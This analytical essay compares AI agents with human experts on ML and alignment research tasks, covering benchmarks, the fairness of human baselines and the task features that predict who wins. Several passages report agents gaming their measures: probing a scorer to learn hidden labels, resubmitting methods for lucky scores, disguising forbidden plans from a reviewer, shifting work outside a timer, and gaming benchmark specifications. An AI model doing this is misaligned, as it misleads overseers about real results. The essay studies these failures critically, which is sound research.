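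The rewriting agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, reads earlier versions and their grades, then changes the best one. The new version runs on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tries a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, contest-style optimisation and scaffold design, with a set dollar budget for each task. It can see one score while it works, but its grade comes from private data. It replaces the old version only if its grade is higher.

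In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, the product of two years of engineering, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its full history at every step. The final version switches among five general strategies, and every five steps it tries a different one on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter on the benchmarks Weco used later. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within the same budget.

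Srikanth and colleagues tested the final version on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. It matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the earlier tasks. But a version from halfway through the run did better than the final one on the weather task and on Kaggle contests, so a higher grade was only a rough guide to performance elsewhere.

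Improvements might compound if a better research agent is also better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using the halfway version to do the rewriting and comparing it with Weco's own agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. These results provide no evidence of compounding, though three runs per agent are too few to detect a modest difference.

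### The objection that people did the hard part

Critics can reply that people did the hardest work in these experiments by deciding what to measure, and that the agents only had to search. Wen and colleagues turned a question about future AI systems into a problem with a numerical answer, chose two models with a useful gap between them, and prepared data that agents couldn't easily exploit. Chen and colleagues relied on benchmarks that other researchers had spent years developing.

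When Claude Opus 4.8 had benchmark scores to improve, it found better methods than experienced safety researchers had proposed. In the shadow evaluations, where it had a research question but no score, experts rejected both of its papers. The scaffolds and standards of comparison were different, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but we would expect these results if choosing the measure were the hard part.

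A score may not be enough even for ordinary engineering. SWE-fficiency measures how much agents speed up real software compared with human experts. OpenHands (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out, the best agents achieved less than 0.23 times the experts' speedup, partly because they chose the wrong file or function about 71% of the time. The exact figure deserves some caution because Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that unstable running times and scoring rules can affect results on this kind of benchmark.

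Errors in an imperfect measure also matter more when a search tries many methods. Suppose the true quality of 150 methods varies with a standard deviation of one unit, and the proxy adds independent random errors of the same size. The method with the best proxy score will appear to be about 3.7 units better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 1.9. The method is still good, but about half of its apparent advantage comes from random error in the proxy.

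As with GPU kernels, a second check can catch this kind of luck but not an error that both measures share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this concern about safety research. When a task is hard to supervise, agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers may then be confident in an unsafe system. This would be worse than an obvious failure, which would at least show the developers that they have no solution.

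### Gaps between the proxy and the goal

The weak-to-strong study has the clearest examples of such errors. On the maths task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and whether that model tended to be right, and also wrote tests and ran the code. These tricks all raised the score without using the weak teacher, so researchers learned nothing from them about how to supervise a stronger system.

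Agents also exploited the scorer. For the five test examples they were least sure of, they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which told them the true label. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when Wen and colleagues allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

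None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and fixing one didn't stop agents from finding others. High-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the separate test sets, which contained different or harder problems, so a standard check on new problems would have missed the flaw. Wen and colleagues ran their main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit. They recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

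Chen and colleagues found less cheating, flagging 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. These agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, so the rate may be higher for agents that do.

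Agents can also produce misleading results without cheating. When they tried to raise their score on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel. These methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks, but in Petri audits the winning method for power seeking did much better and the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

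Optimising a score doesn't always increase cheating. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up GPU kernels in isolation, then put the kernels into real training programs to measure how much of the speedup remained. The original agent exploited the isolated test in 55% of 38 cases and the final version in 32%, although the selection process had never measured exploitation. Weco's own agent exploited it in 39%, only about three more cases than the final version. During the same run, AIDE² found and repaired a bug in one private scoring script that made it crash on every test case if a single case failed.

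### Designing better measures

Wen and colleagues largely accept that choosing the measure is the hard part. They argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting. Agents would still do a large share of the work, because one good measure can score thousands of attempts. Chen and colleagues similarly expect people to choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

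They also have evidence that careful measurement narrows the gap. Their agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without damaging other abilities, and the resulting methods held up on unseen benchmarks, in audits and on larger models. The private grades in AIDE² provided a similar check. These precautions give much stronger evidence than a rising score on one test, though they don't rule out a shared flaw.

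Wen and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people train capable models using imperfect judgments, even on work that nobody can score properly. Progress on one scorable problem would then help with many unscorable ones. But the half-point gain on Sonnet 4 gives little reason to think that the agents' methods are general enough yet.

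Chen and colleagues note that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmarks yet, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make every test slow. They propose training models to forecast new failures and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a realistic test, but they haven't shown that either would work.

The objection would be much weaker if agents could design good measures themselves. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, which suggests that agents can't yet do this reliably.

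## Whether the human baselines are fair

All five views are meant to explain why agents beat people at some tasks and lose at others, so each depends on who those people were and what conditions they worked under. Some human baselines are weak, which makes agents look better than they are, and others are strong, which makes them look worse.

| Problem with the baseline | Example | Side it favours |
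|---|---|---|
| Experts new to the task | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code | Agent |
| Short time limit | RE-Bench's experts spent most of their two-hour budget reading | Agent |
| Little incentive | People had little reason to finish METR's longest tasks | Agent |
| Few attempts | Safety researchers offered about four ideas per alignment failure and never saw a score, while agents scored about 150 methods | Agent |
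| A program in place of an expert | NVIDIA's AI agents wrote the baselines for SOL-ExecBench | Agent |
| The best of thousands of competitors | A gold medal in a large Kaggle contest means beating nearly everyone who entered | Human |
| A record built over years | The NanoGPT speedrun record combines the work of many participants | Human |

Whether agents appear to match or beat human experts can depend on the choice of baseline alone. In Li and colleagues' Kaggle experiments, the same submissions beat the median human team in 90.7% of attempts but won gold in only 53.8%.

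Several reported wins depend heavily on the human baseline, including the agents' fourfold lead at two hours on RE-Bench and the win over the safety researchers. Other wins are more secure. In 2024 two agents wrote faster kernels than any of RE-Bench's nine kernel experts did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored above the reference solutions on average.

Some of the agents' losses depend just as much on the choice of baseline, notably on PostTrainBench, which compares agents with a company's finished product. The paper rejections in the shadow evaluations are not affected, because graders judged the papers by a conference's standards.

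### The dispute over METR's human times

Critics have focused most on the human times behind METR's time horizons. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times are much too long. If a task takes a contractor five hours but a specialist only one, an agent that completes it gets credit for five hours of work.

Most of the original tasks came from a set for which METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks. METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, about three per task. In recordings of 50 attempts that METR watched, the engineers spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

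Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower engineers earned more. But METR paid bonuses too, which weakens the objection. The fastest successful engineer on a task received the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone had taken. At $75 an hour, the bonus on a task that averaged four hours would be $300. With three evenly matched engineers, each would expect $100 from it on average, more than the $75 for working an extra hour.

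Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time horizon work, agrees in a January 2026 note for METR that top engineers would be faster. But he also describes a bias in the other direction. METR left failed human attempts out of its averages because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If two engineers finished a task in two hours and a third gave up after eight, METR would record a two-hour task, although the third attempt suggests that some engineers would need more than eight.

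In November, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and found that counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become 12.8 to 14.7 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the correction equals one to two months of progress. The correction should be smaller if many of the failures were unrelated to difficulty.

The reanalysis also tested Witkin's claim that the uncertainty in the human times would be enormous if anyone calculated it. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error matters far more, since the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if every human time were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. At the current rate of progress, that shift equals only about four months, and a fivefold error equals about eight.

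These conversions assume that the error is about the same for short and long tasks. Witkin doubts this, because specialist knowledge might save hours on a long task but almost nothing on a one-minute task. If so, agents are improving more slowly than METR's graph shows. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the graph would understate agents' progress. Testing this second possibility requires data that METR hasn't released.

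Kwa acknowledges in a note that most of the longest tasks have only estimated lengths, so there is often no measured human time to correct. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that these tasks more often have "guesstimated" times, which makes the horizons of the newest models much noisier. When an agent completes a task listed as a week of work, that week may therefore be someone's estimate of how long a human would take.

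### Motivation and human success rates

Poor motivation has a larger effect when researchers compare success rates instead of times. People, like agents, fail more often as tasks get longer, but METR measures an agent's time horizon at a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the task length at which an agent becomes less reliable than people.

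The essay also appeared under the title *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The figure is so large because Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length about as gradually as people's did. The two curves are therefore nearly parallel, and a tiny change in either one can move the point where they cross very far.

METR plays down its human success rates because it gave people too little incentive to finish long tasks. The essay accepts that better-motivated people would probably outperform Claude again, until a newer model caught up. The proposal is sensible, since nobody expects human engineers to succeed every time, but it requires much better human data than METR has.

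### When the baseline is a published record

Published records vary in strength as baselines. On AIRS-Bench, one of the four records that agents beat came from a forecasting model that nobody had tuned on the dataset. Long-running contests are much harder to win, and the result depends on which year's record the agent has to beat.

The company Fulcrum shows this in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. The task is to train a model to classify small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, as quickly as possible on one GPU. The best published solution took 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 cut this by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by training on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later. This trick is common in contests with larger pictures, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it.

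Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the same solution, so Fulcrum gave them the previous record, 2.59 seconds, to start from. They improved on that starting point by about 23%. Although this is a larger percentage than Fable 5's, most of it came from shortening the training schedule, which Fulcrum had lengthened so that the old record would reliably reach 94%.

The rules also have to be the same for agents and humans. Fulcrum's automatic timer first measured a 22% improvement for Fable 5. Some of this came from moving work to before the timer started, and Fulcrum removed such changes by hand, which left 7.6%. Models had also memorised whole record-setting programs, so an agent that starts from a simple program can appear to rediscover years of human work that it is actually recalling.

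### People who work with agents

All of these baselines are also becoming dated because few engineers still work without AI. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a second study that August, but the data became unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so the study would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

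Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without them, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

An engineering manager today is more likely to choose between an agent working alone and an engineer who uses one than between an agent and an engineer without one. Some of the wins reported for agents also involved people. Prime Intellect's team stepped in about 100 times during the May speedrun, and a data scientist directed the agents that won the telecom contest on Kaggle.

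### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Without random assignment, the better engineers might have chosen the newer model, and METR would then have credited the model with their skill.

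Each participant had eight hours of active human time. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The 1.8-times speed-up refers to how much sooner the Fable 5 group reached the same level as the Opus 4.6 group, not to how fast the final scripts ran. Progress on this kind of task usually slows as the easy improvements run out. If the Opus 4.6 group improved little in its last few hours, a small advantage in quality would have been enough for the Fable 5 group to reach that level hours earlier. A similar gain on an open research question would be much more surprising, because a computer can score this task automatically.

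The pilot provides no direct evidence about agents working alone, because both groups included people. The 1.8-fold speed-up could mean that Fable 5 did nearly all the work and would have done about as well by itself, or that it was a better assistant to people who still made the important choices. To find out which, METR would have to run Fable 5 on the same script without a person.

The benefit of human input varied in other experiments. Researchers' suggestions helped the agents in the weak-to-strong study but not in the study of ten alignment failures.

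### Comparing costs

The comparison in the weak-to-strong study looks fairer by cost than by hours. The agents worked for 800 hours and the two researchers for about 112. But METR's estimate of $2,500 for 16 hours of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun implies a rate of about $156 an hour. At that rate, the researchers' time would have cost about $17,500, close to the agents' $18,000. For similar money, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and the researchers 23%. However, the researchers only tuned existing methods, and neither cost includes the work of designing the problem and its scorer.

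In the May speedrun, by contrast, the agents' win appears to have been expensive. Claude Code beat the human record by 2%, and the two agents together used 14,000 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost $14,000. At METR's estimate of $2,500 for each further 1%, the same gain would have cost about $5,000 in human labour. The comparison is loose, because METR and Prime Intellect studied different versions of the contest and people's experiments also need GPUs.

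For most of the other results, a cost comparison isn't possible. Fulcrum, for example, allowed each agent 100 million tokens but doesn't estimate how many hours people spent on either CIFAR-10 record.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use engineers who already know the kind of system they have to improve, and would pay them more for better results, not for longer hours. They would have the same starting code, hardware, scorer and rules as the agent, and enough time to work on the task after reading the material. Several people would attempt each task, so readers could see whether an agent had beaten the median engineer or the best one. The results would include failed attempts and show how each side's score rose with the money spent.

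METR's pilot already uses random assignment. It would also need a group of agents working alone and, if people agreed to join, a group of people working without AI.

The test should also measure whether an employer would accept the work. METR found in March that maintainers would reject about half of the recent agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A comparison based only on automatic scores would miss these shortfalls.

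Such tests are affordable for short tasks. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that timing people with the latest AI on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with specialists in a field such as AI research. The lower estimate implies a rate of $200 an hour, but even at that rate, RE-Bench's 71 eight-hour attempts would cost about $114,000. Researchers would also have to pay for new attempts whenever a better model came out, because the engineers would be using it too.

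## Which task features still predict the winner when tested together

Even a perfectly fair human baseline wouldn't settle which of the five views is right, because the task features they are based on usually occur together. For example, an agent can time a GPU kernel in seconds and at little cost, the goal is clear, the usual methods are public, and an expert can make good progress in a day. When agents win at kernels, the result fits the views based on fast scoring, familiarity and length, and it also fits the judgment view because the task needs little judgment. An open research question is slow to score, vague, less familiar and long, so a loss there fits every view too.

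### Why the features come together

Some of these features cause others. People can't write a scorer until they know what they want, so scored tasks tend to have clear goals. Once a task has a fast scorer, companies can train models on it, and the task becomes familiar.

Most of METR's tasks that take people between one minute and 16 hours come from the HCAST set, whose task descriptions are public. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the HCAST tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering, and a developer could easily make or buy training data for similar tasks. A developer might do this even without trying to raise its benchmark score, since customers pay for the same skills.

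A fast scorer may help an agent both during training and while it works on the task, and an ordinary benchmark result can't show how much each effect contributes. Greenblatt suspects that feedback during the task matters more, but this is still only an impression.

Benchmark designers' choice of tasks strengthens the pattern. Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that a program could score, and few of those tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. Long tasks are also scarce, because people have to spend days on each one to provide a baseline.

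Suppose a researcher has 20 tasks. Nine have both a fast scorer and familiar methods, nine have neither, one has only the scorer, and one has only the familiar methods. If agents win the nine tasks with both features and lose the nine with neither, either feature alone predicts all 18 results. The researcher then has only the other two tasks to tell the features apart, and luck could decide either of them.

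Adding more tasks of the same kind helps only slowly. If two features have a correlation of *r* across tasks, estimating their separate effects takes

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

times as many tasks as it would if the features were unrelated. In this example *r* is 0.8, so the researcher needs 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision. At 0.95, it would take ten times as many.

### The features side by side

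The table lists the main kinds of task on which researchers have compared agents with people. The entries for reliability, clarity and familiarity are judgments, which are hard to make fairly when the outcomes are already known.

| Task | Feedback time | Scorer reliability | Clarity of goal | Familiarity | Human hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Seconds to minutes | Good, but agents exploit gaps | Exact | High | About 8 | Agents level with experts or ahead |
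| Tuning a small model | 5 minutes | Good | Exact | High | Not measured | Agents improved an expert's code but lost to classical algorithms |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 10 minutes, or hours to confirm a record | Noisy, good after repeats | Exact | High for known optimisers | About 16 per 1% gain | Narrow win with internet access, loss without it |
| Post-training | Up to hours | Fair, needs checks for cheating | Clear | High for fine-tuning | Teams, not timed | Agents behind the developers overall |
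| Kaggle contests | Minutes to hours, on data the agent holds back | Fair | Exact | High | Under 2 to over 10 | Agents usually beat the median team and win gold about half the time |
| Reproducing papers | None until submission | Fair | Clear | Paper gives the method | Over 48 | PhDs ahead of a 2024 model; 14% of tasks fully reproduced in 2026 |
| Scored alignment research | Under 2 hours | Fair, open to exploits | Clear, through a proxy | Survey or earlier methods available | 8 per idea, or 112 in all | Agents well ahead of limited human efforts |
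| Choosing between proposals | None | Experts often disagree | Vague | Unclear | About 10 minutes each | Most models close to guessing |
| Open research questions | None until review | Reviewers often disagree | Vague | Mixed | Months | Experts rejected both papers |

Choosing between proposals is the best test of the view that task length predicts whether agents or experts win. Of the 19 models tested, 18 were not clearly better than guessing, even though an expert needs only minutes for each proposal. If length predicted the winner, an agent that can finish a week of programming should find this task easy. Scored alignment research is also evidence against the view, since agents did well there on long work, but the human efforts they beat were limited.

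The speedrun comes closest to separating the effect of familiarity from that of scoring. When Prime Intellect banned known ideas but kept the same scorer, its agents stopped making progress. This suggests that familiarity matters, though such a ban would slow any engineer down, and no human group worked under it.

Agents do well in Kaggle contests by scoring their own work, which suggests that they don't need the true score quickly. This result easily fits the view that familiarity with a task predicts the winner, but it fits the view that fast scoring predicts the winner only if the agents' own scores count.

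Paper-reproduction tasks do little to show whether task length or fast scoring better predicts the winner. The method is known and the goal is clear, but the work is long and the agent gets no score along the way, so both features predict that the agent will have difficulty.

### METR's messiness ratings

METR rated tasks for messiness to try to measure the effect of features other than length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the latest version of the time horizon paper, defines the 16 factors used in the ratings. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. Several factors correspond closely to one of the five views.

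| Factor | When a task has it | View it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| No provided verification | The agent has no ready way to check its answer or score midway | Fast scoring |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | Familiarity |
| Implicit generalisability | A solver could meet the stated conditions with something useless, and the scorer checks for this | Judgment |
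| Non-explicit scoring | The instructions leave out something about the scoring that affects what the agent should do | Vague work |
| Limited resource | The agent can use something only a few times, such as guesses at an answer | Cost |

On HCAST tasks, each extra messiness factor lowered agents' average success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the time the task takes people would predict. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in success rate that task length left unexplained.

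This is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but the total messiness score can't show which factors lowered performance. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they thought would trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect. They warn that the score may be less predictive for much later models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few were both short and messy. If the length curve overestimates success on long tasks, some of that error will be attributed to messiness.

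The ratings also cover a narrow range. The average task had 3.2 factors and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The data therefore don't include the tasks that matter most to the judgment view.

After allowing for length, models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, which also suggests that length isn't the only feature that matters. Some other feature of the tasks could explain this, but so could errors in the human times, since a task whose listed time is too short looks surprisingly hard for every model.

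Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when they had no easy way to check an answer. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required guessing a hidden function using probes that had to be used sparingly. These puzzles are also unlike ordinary programming, so here again the difficulty could come from either the limited checking or the unfamiliar kind of task.

In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues made a messier version of a single task, which was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to read. People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded more often, 50% of the time instead of 34%.

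The hint misled o1 because it mentioned the "AR report" when the report was called the "ARA report", so the agent often searched for the wrong phrase, found nothing and guessed. With about 100 runs in total, split evenly, the difference between the two versions would have a standard error of around ten points, so o1's gain could be luck. Still, there is no sign that the agent found the messier task harder, although it took people twice as long, so features that make a task harder for people may not do so for agents.

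### A test of about 25 features

An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 used METR's data to test the popular explanations one at a time. GPT-5.4, placed inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the tools an agent would have, rated the task on about 25 features, nearly all as yes or no. These included whether an agent can easily check its exact score, whether the task resembles what companies train on, whether known approaches are enough, and whether a large team could finish it much faster than one person.

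The author then calculated how much harder or easier each task was for agents than its length predicted. If a model's time horizon curve predicts a 60% success rate on a task and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is 20 percentage points easier than expected. The author averaged these differences over four models from late 2025 and early 2026, then compared tasks with each feature to tasks without it.

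Before running the full analysis, the author named three features as the most promising. One covered tasks that need no new ideas and whose results take few resources to check. Another covered tasks that an agent could solve either by improving its score in small steps with known approaches or by following an obvious recipe. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a wider set of features, only one, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. It was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

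With this many features, one borderline result is easy to get by chance. It is slight support for the familiarity view at most.

The author still thinks agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and mostly blames the method and the data for not showing this. GPT-5.4 rated the tasks without seeing their solutions, which makes it hard to judge whether a task needs a new idea. Yes-or-no ratings also lose detail. METR gives a run zero if the agent cheats, even on a task it could have solved honestly. The author also suspects that several features matter and interact, so none stands out alone.

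Random errors in human times, which ErnestScribbler examined, can also easily hide a modest effect. Suppose a four-hour task is listed as two hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon would be expected to succeed half the time, but if its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of task length, its true chance is about 36%. The task will look 14 points harder than expected, whatever its features are.

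The choice of tasks is probably the most serious limitation. Every task in the data has an automatic scorer and a well-defined goal, so the data can't show whether either feature affects who wins. The null result is a reason to doubt that any simple feature explains the differences among METR's tasks, but it provides little evidence about the difference between a GPU kernel and an open research question.

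This result is also hard to reconcile with the messiness ratings, which showed a fairly large effect in many of the same tasks. Adding up 16 ratings cancels some of the error in each, so the total may show an effect that single features don't. The models also differ, and obstacles that hindered agents in 2023 and 2024 may no longer hinder those of 2026, as Kwa and colleagues warned.

### MirrorCode: long work with an exact specification

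Most long tasks are also vague, but the programming tasks in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* are long and precisely specified. They involve software engineering rather than machine learning, so they bear on the views only indirectly. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input, read the documentation, and check its own version against a set of visible tests. The new program must give exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the answers in a table.

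Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need two to 17 weeks, though nobody has timed a person on the task. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's strict rule. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the first results with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

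Agents do better on these tasks than on METR's other long tasks. A METR researcher, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong critique of METR's measurements, wrote that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the existing suite and that agents had partly mastered it while it was still in development. Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, also distinguishes METR's usual tasks, which aren't highly precise, from extremely well-specified ones.

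MirrorCode is good evidence that length alone doesn't stop agents from succeeding, but it doesn't show which other feature of the tasks makes success possible. METR has suggested that the precise, checkable specification may help, and that companies may already train on similar tasks. Models have probably also seen the original programs' code in training. However, Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the results. A program with 40 commands is also easy to divide into parts, which may help agents.

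*ProgramBench* offers a rough comparison with MirrorCode. Both ask agents to rebuild programs from the working program and its documentation, but only MirrorCode also supplies example tests. None of nine models fully rebuilt any of ProgramBench's 200 programs, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of them. MirrorCode's visible tests may account for some of the difference, but program size could too, because ProgramBench includes programs far larger than gotree, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

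### DeltaML-Bench: clear scores in untidy repositories

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) contains 48 machine learning tasks, each with a clear metric. Agents received a research paper, its public code, its dataset and its published score, and tried to beat that score. They had to work with the materials as the researchers had left them, including unfamiliar layouts and awkward software dependencies. They could request scores as they worked.

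Moukpe and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, with two scaffolds. Modular is a basic scaffold adapted from METR's. ARG explores several lines of work, drops the weaker ones and analyses failures before trying again. They tested each pairing of model and scaffold with both four six-hour runs and two 12-hour runs per task, which makes eight configurations with 24 hours per task each. A run succeeds if it beats the published score by any amount.

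| Model and scaffold | Success, 6-hour runs | Success, 12-hour runs | Gaming, 6-hour runs | Gaming, 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 with ARG improved on published scores by about 10% on average. But in six of the eight configurations the median gain was zero, so agents made no progress on at least half the tasks. The five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the configuration.

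A clear metric is therefore not enough, at least for these models. Much of the difficulty may come from slow feedback, since Moukpe and colleagues accepted repositories that needed up to 24 hours of training, four times as long as the six-hour runs. The differences between fields are just as ambiguous. With ARG, the two models succeeded in 53% and 58% of six-hour runs on tables and similar data, but in only 18% on graphs and molecules. They may have done better on tables because tables are more familiar, or because models for them tend to train faster.

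The individual results suggest that the room a baseline leaves for improvement also matters, a feature none of the five views mentions. No configuration beat the published score on either of two tasks that use CIFAR-10, the small-picture dataset from the speed contest. The dataset is among the most familiar in machine learning and the metric is very clear, but researchers have worked on it for so long that published scores are hard to beat. On a drug-toxicity task whose baseline is an older kind of network, agents succeeded in at least half of the runs in every configuration. This fits the link that Zou and colleagues found between simple search and tasks with many small improvements available.

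The reliability of a task's scorer also depends on the agent's scaffold. On the same tasks with the same checks, auditors caught Claude Sonnet 4 gaming the specification in 47.9% of its 12-hour runs with one scaffold and in none with the other. GPT-5's success rate in six-hour runs more than tripled with the change of scaffold. Predictions from task features alone will miss differences this large. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of ARG was responsible, or how often their checks miss cheating. Their baseline is also a published score rather than a timed expert, so the results don't show how an engineer would have done.

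### An experiment that would separate the features

Comparing different tasks will always leave some doubt, because any two tasks differ in many ways. A better experiment would take one task that agents already win and change only its score. Speeding up a kernel would suit this well. Every solver would have the same starting code, hardware and time limit, and researchers would measure the finished kernels accurately in every condition. Only the feedback during the work would vary:

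- Some solvers would see the exact running time at once.
- Others would see the same number an hour later.
- Others would see it at once but with a large random error added.
- A final group would see a score that sometimes rewarded kernels that don't work.

If fast and reliable scoring decides the outcome, the agents' lead should shrink sharply in the last three groups. If familiarity with the methods decides it, most of the lead should remain, because the methods are as well known as before. If task length decides it, the lead should also change little, as long as the delay doesn't make the task much longer for people. If a fast proxy can replace a slow score, agents with the delayed score should regain much of their lead when they can build their own proxy.

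A delay also reduces the number of attempts that fit into the time limit, so the researchers would need a version in which everyone gets the same number of scored attempts. If the agents' lead returned in that version, the number of attempts would matter rather than the wait itself.

People have to work under the same conditions, because a bad score hurts them too. What matters is how much the agents' lead changes:

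$$D = (A_{\text{fast}} - H_{\text{fast}}) - (A_{\text{slow}} - H_{\text{slow}})$$

Here *A* and *H* are the average normalised scores of agents and humans. Suppose agents score 1.2 and humans 0.7 with fast feedback, and both score 0.6 with slow feedback. Then *D* is 0.5, and the delay has removed the agents' entire lead. If agents and humans instead both lost 0.3 with slow feedback, *D* would be zero, and the delay would have made the task harder without favouring either side.

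The experiment needn't be very large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, 20 attempts in each of the four groups would provide about an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant change when the true change is 0.5. The 40 human attempts would cost about $50,000, assuming eight hours each at the $156 an hour implied by METR's speedrun estimate. That is a little over half of what RE-Bench's 71 attempts would cost at the same rate.

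Researchers could then repeat the test with an unfamiliar task, such as writing kernels for an invented number format with its own rounding rules. If feedback speed and familiarity matter separately, agents should lose part of their lead when feedback is slower or the task is unfamiliar, and lose more when both are true.

No one appears to have published the full experiment, but two studies cover parts of it. Google's MaxKernel team found that a model failed at most kernel tasks when it couldn't run its code, but the change removed error messages and access to programming guides as well as the score. Prime Intellect instead kept the speedrun's scorer and banned known ideas. Neither study tested people under the same restrictions, so they show what agents need to succeed, but not when a human expert would overtake them.
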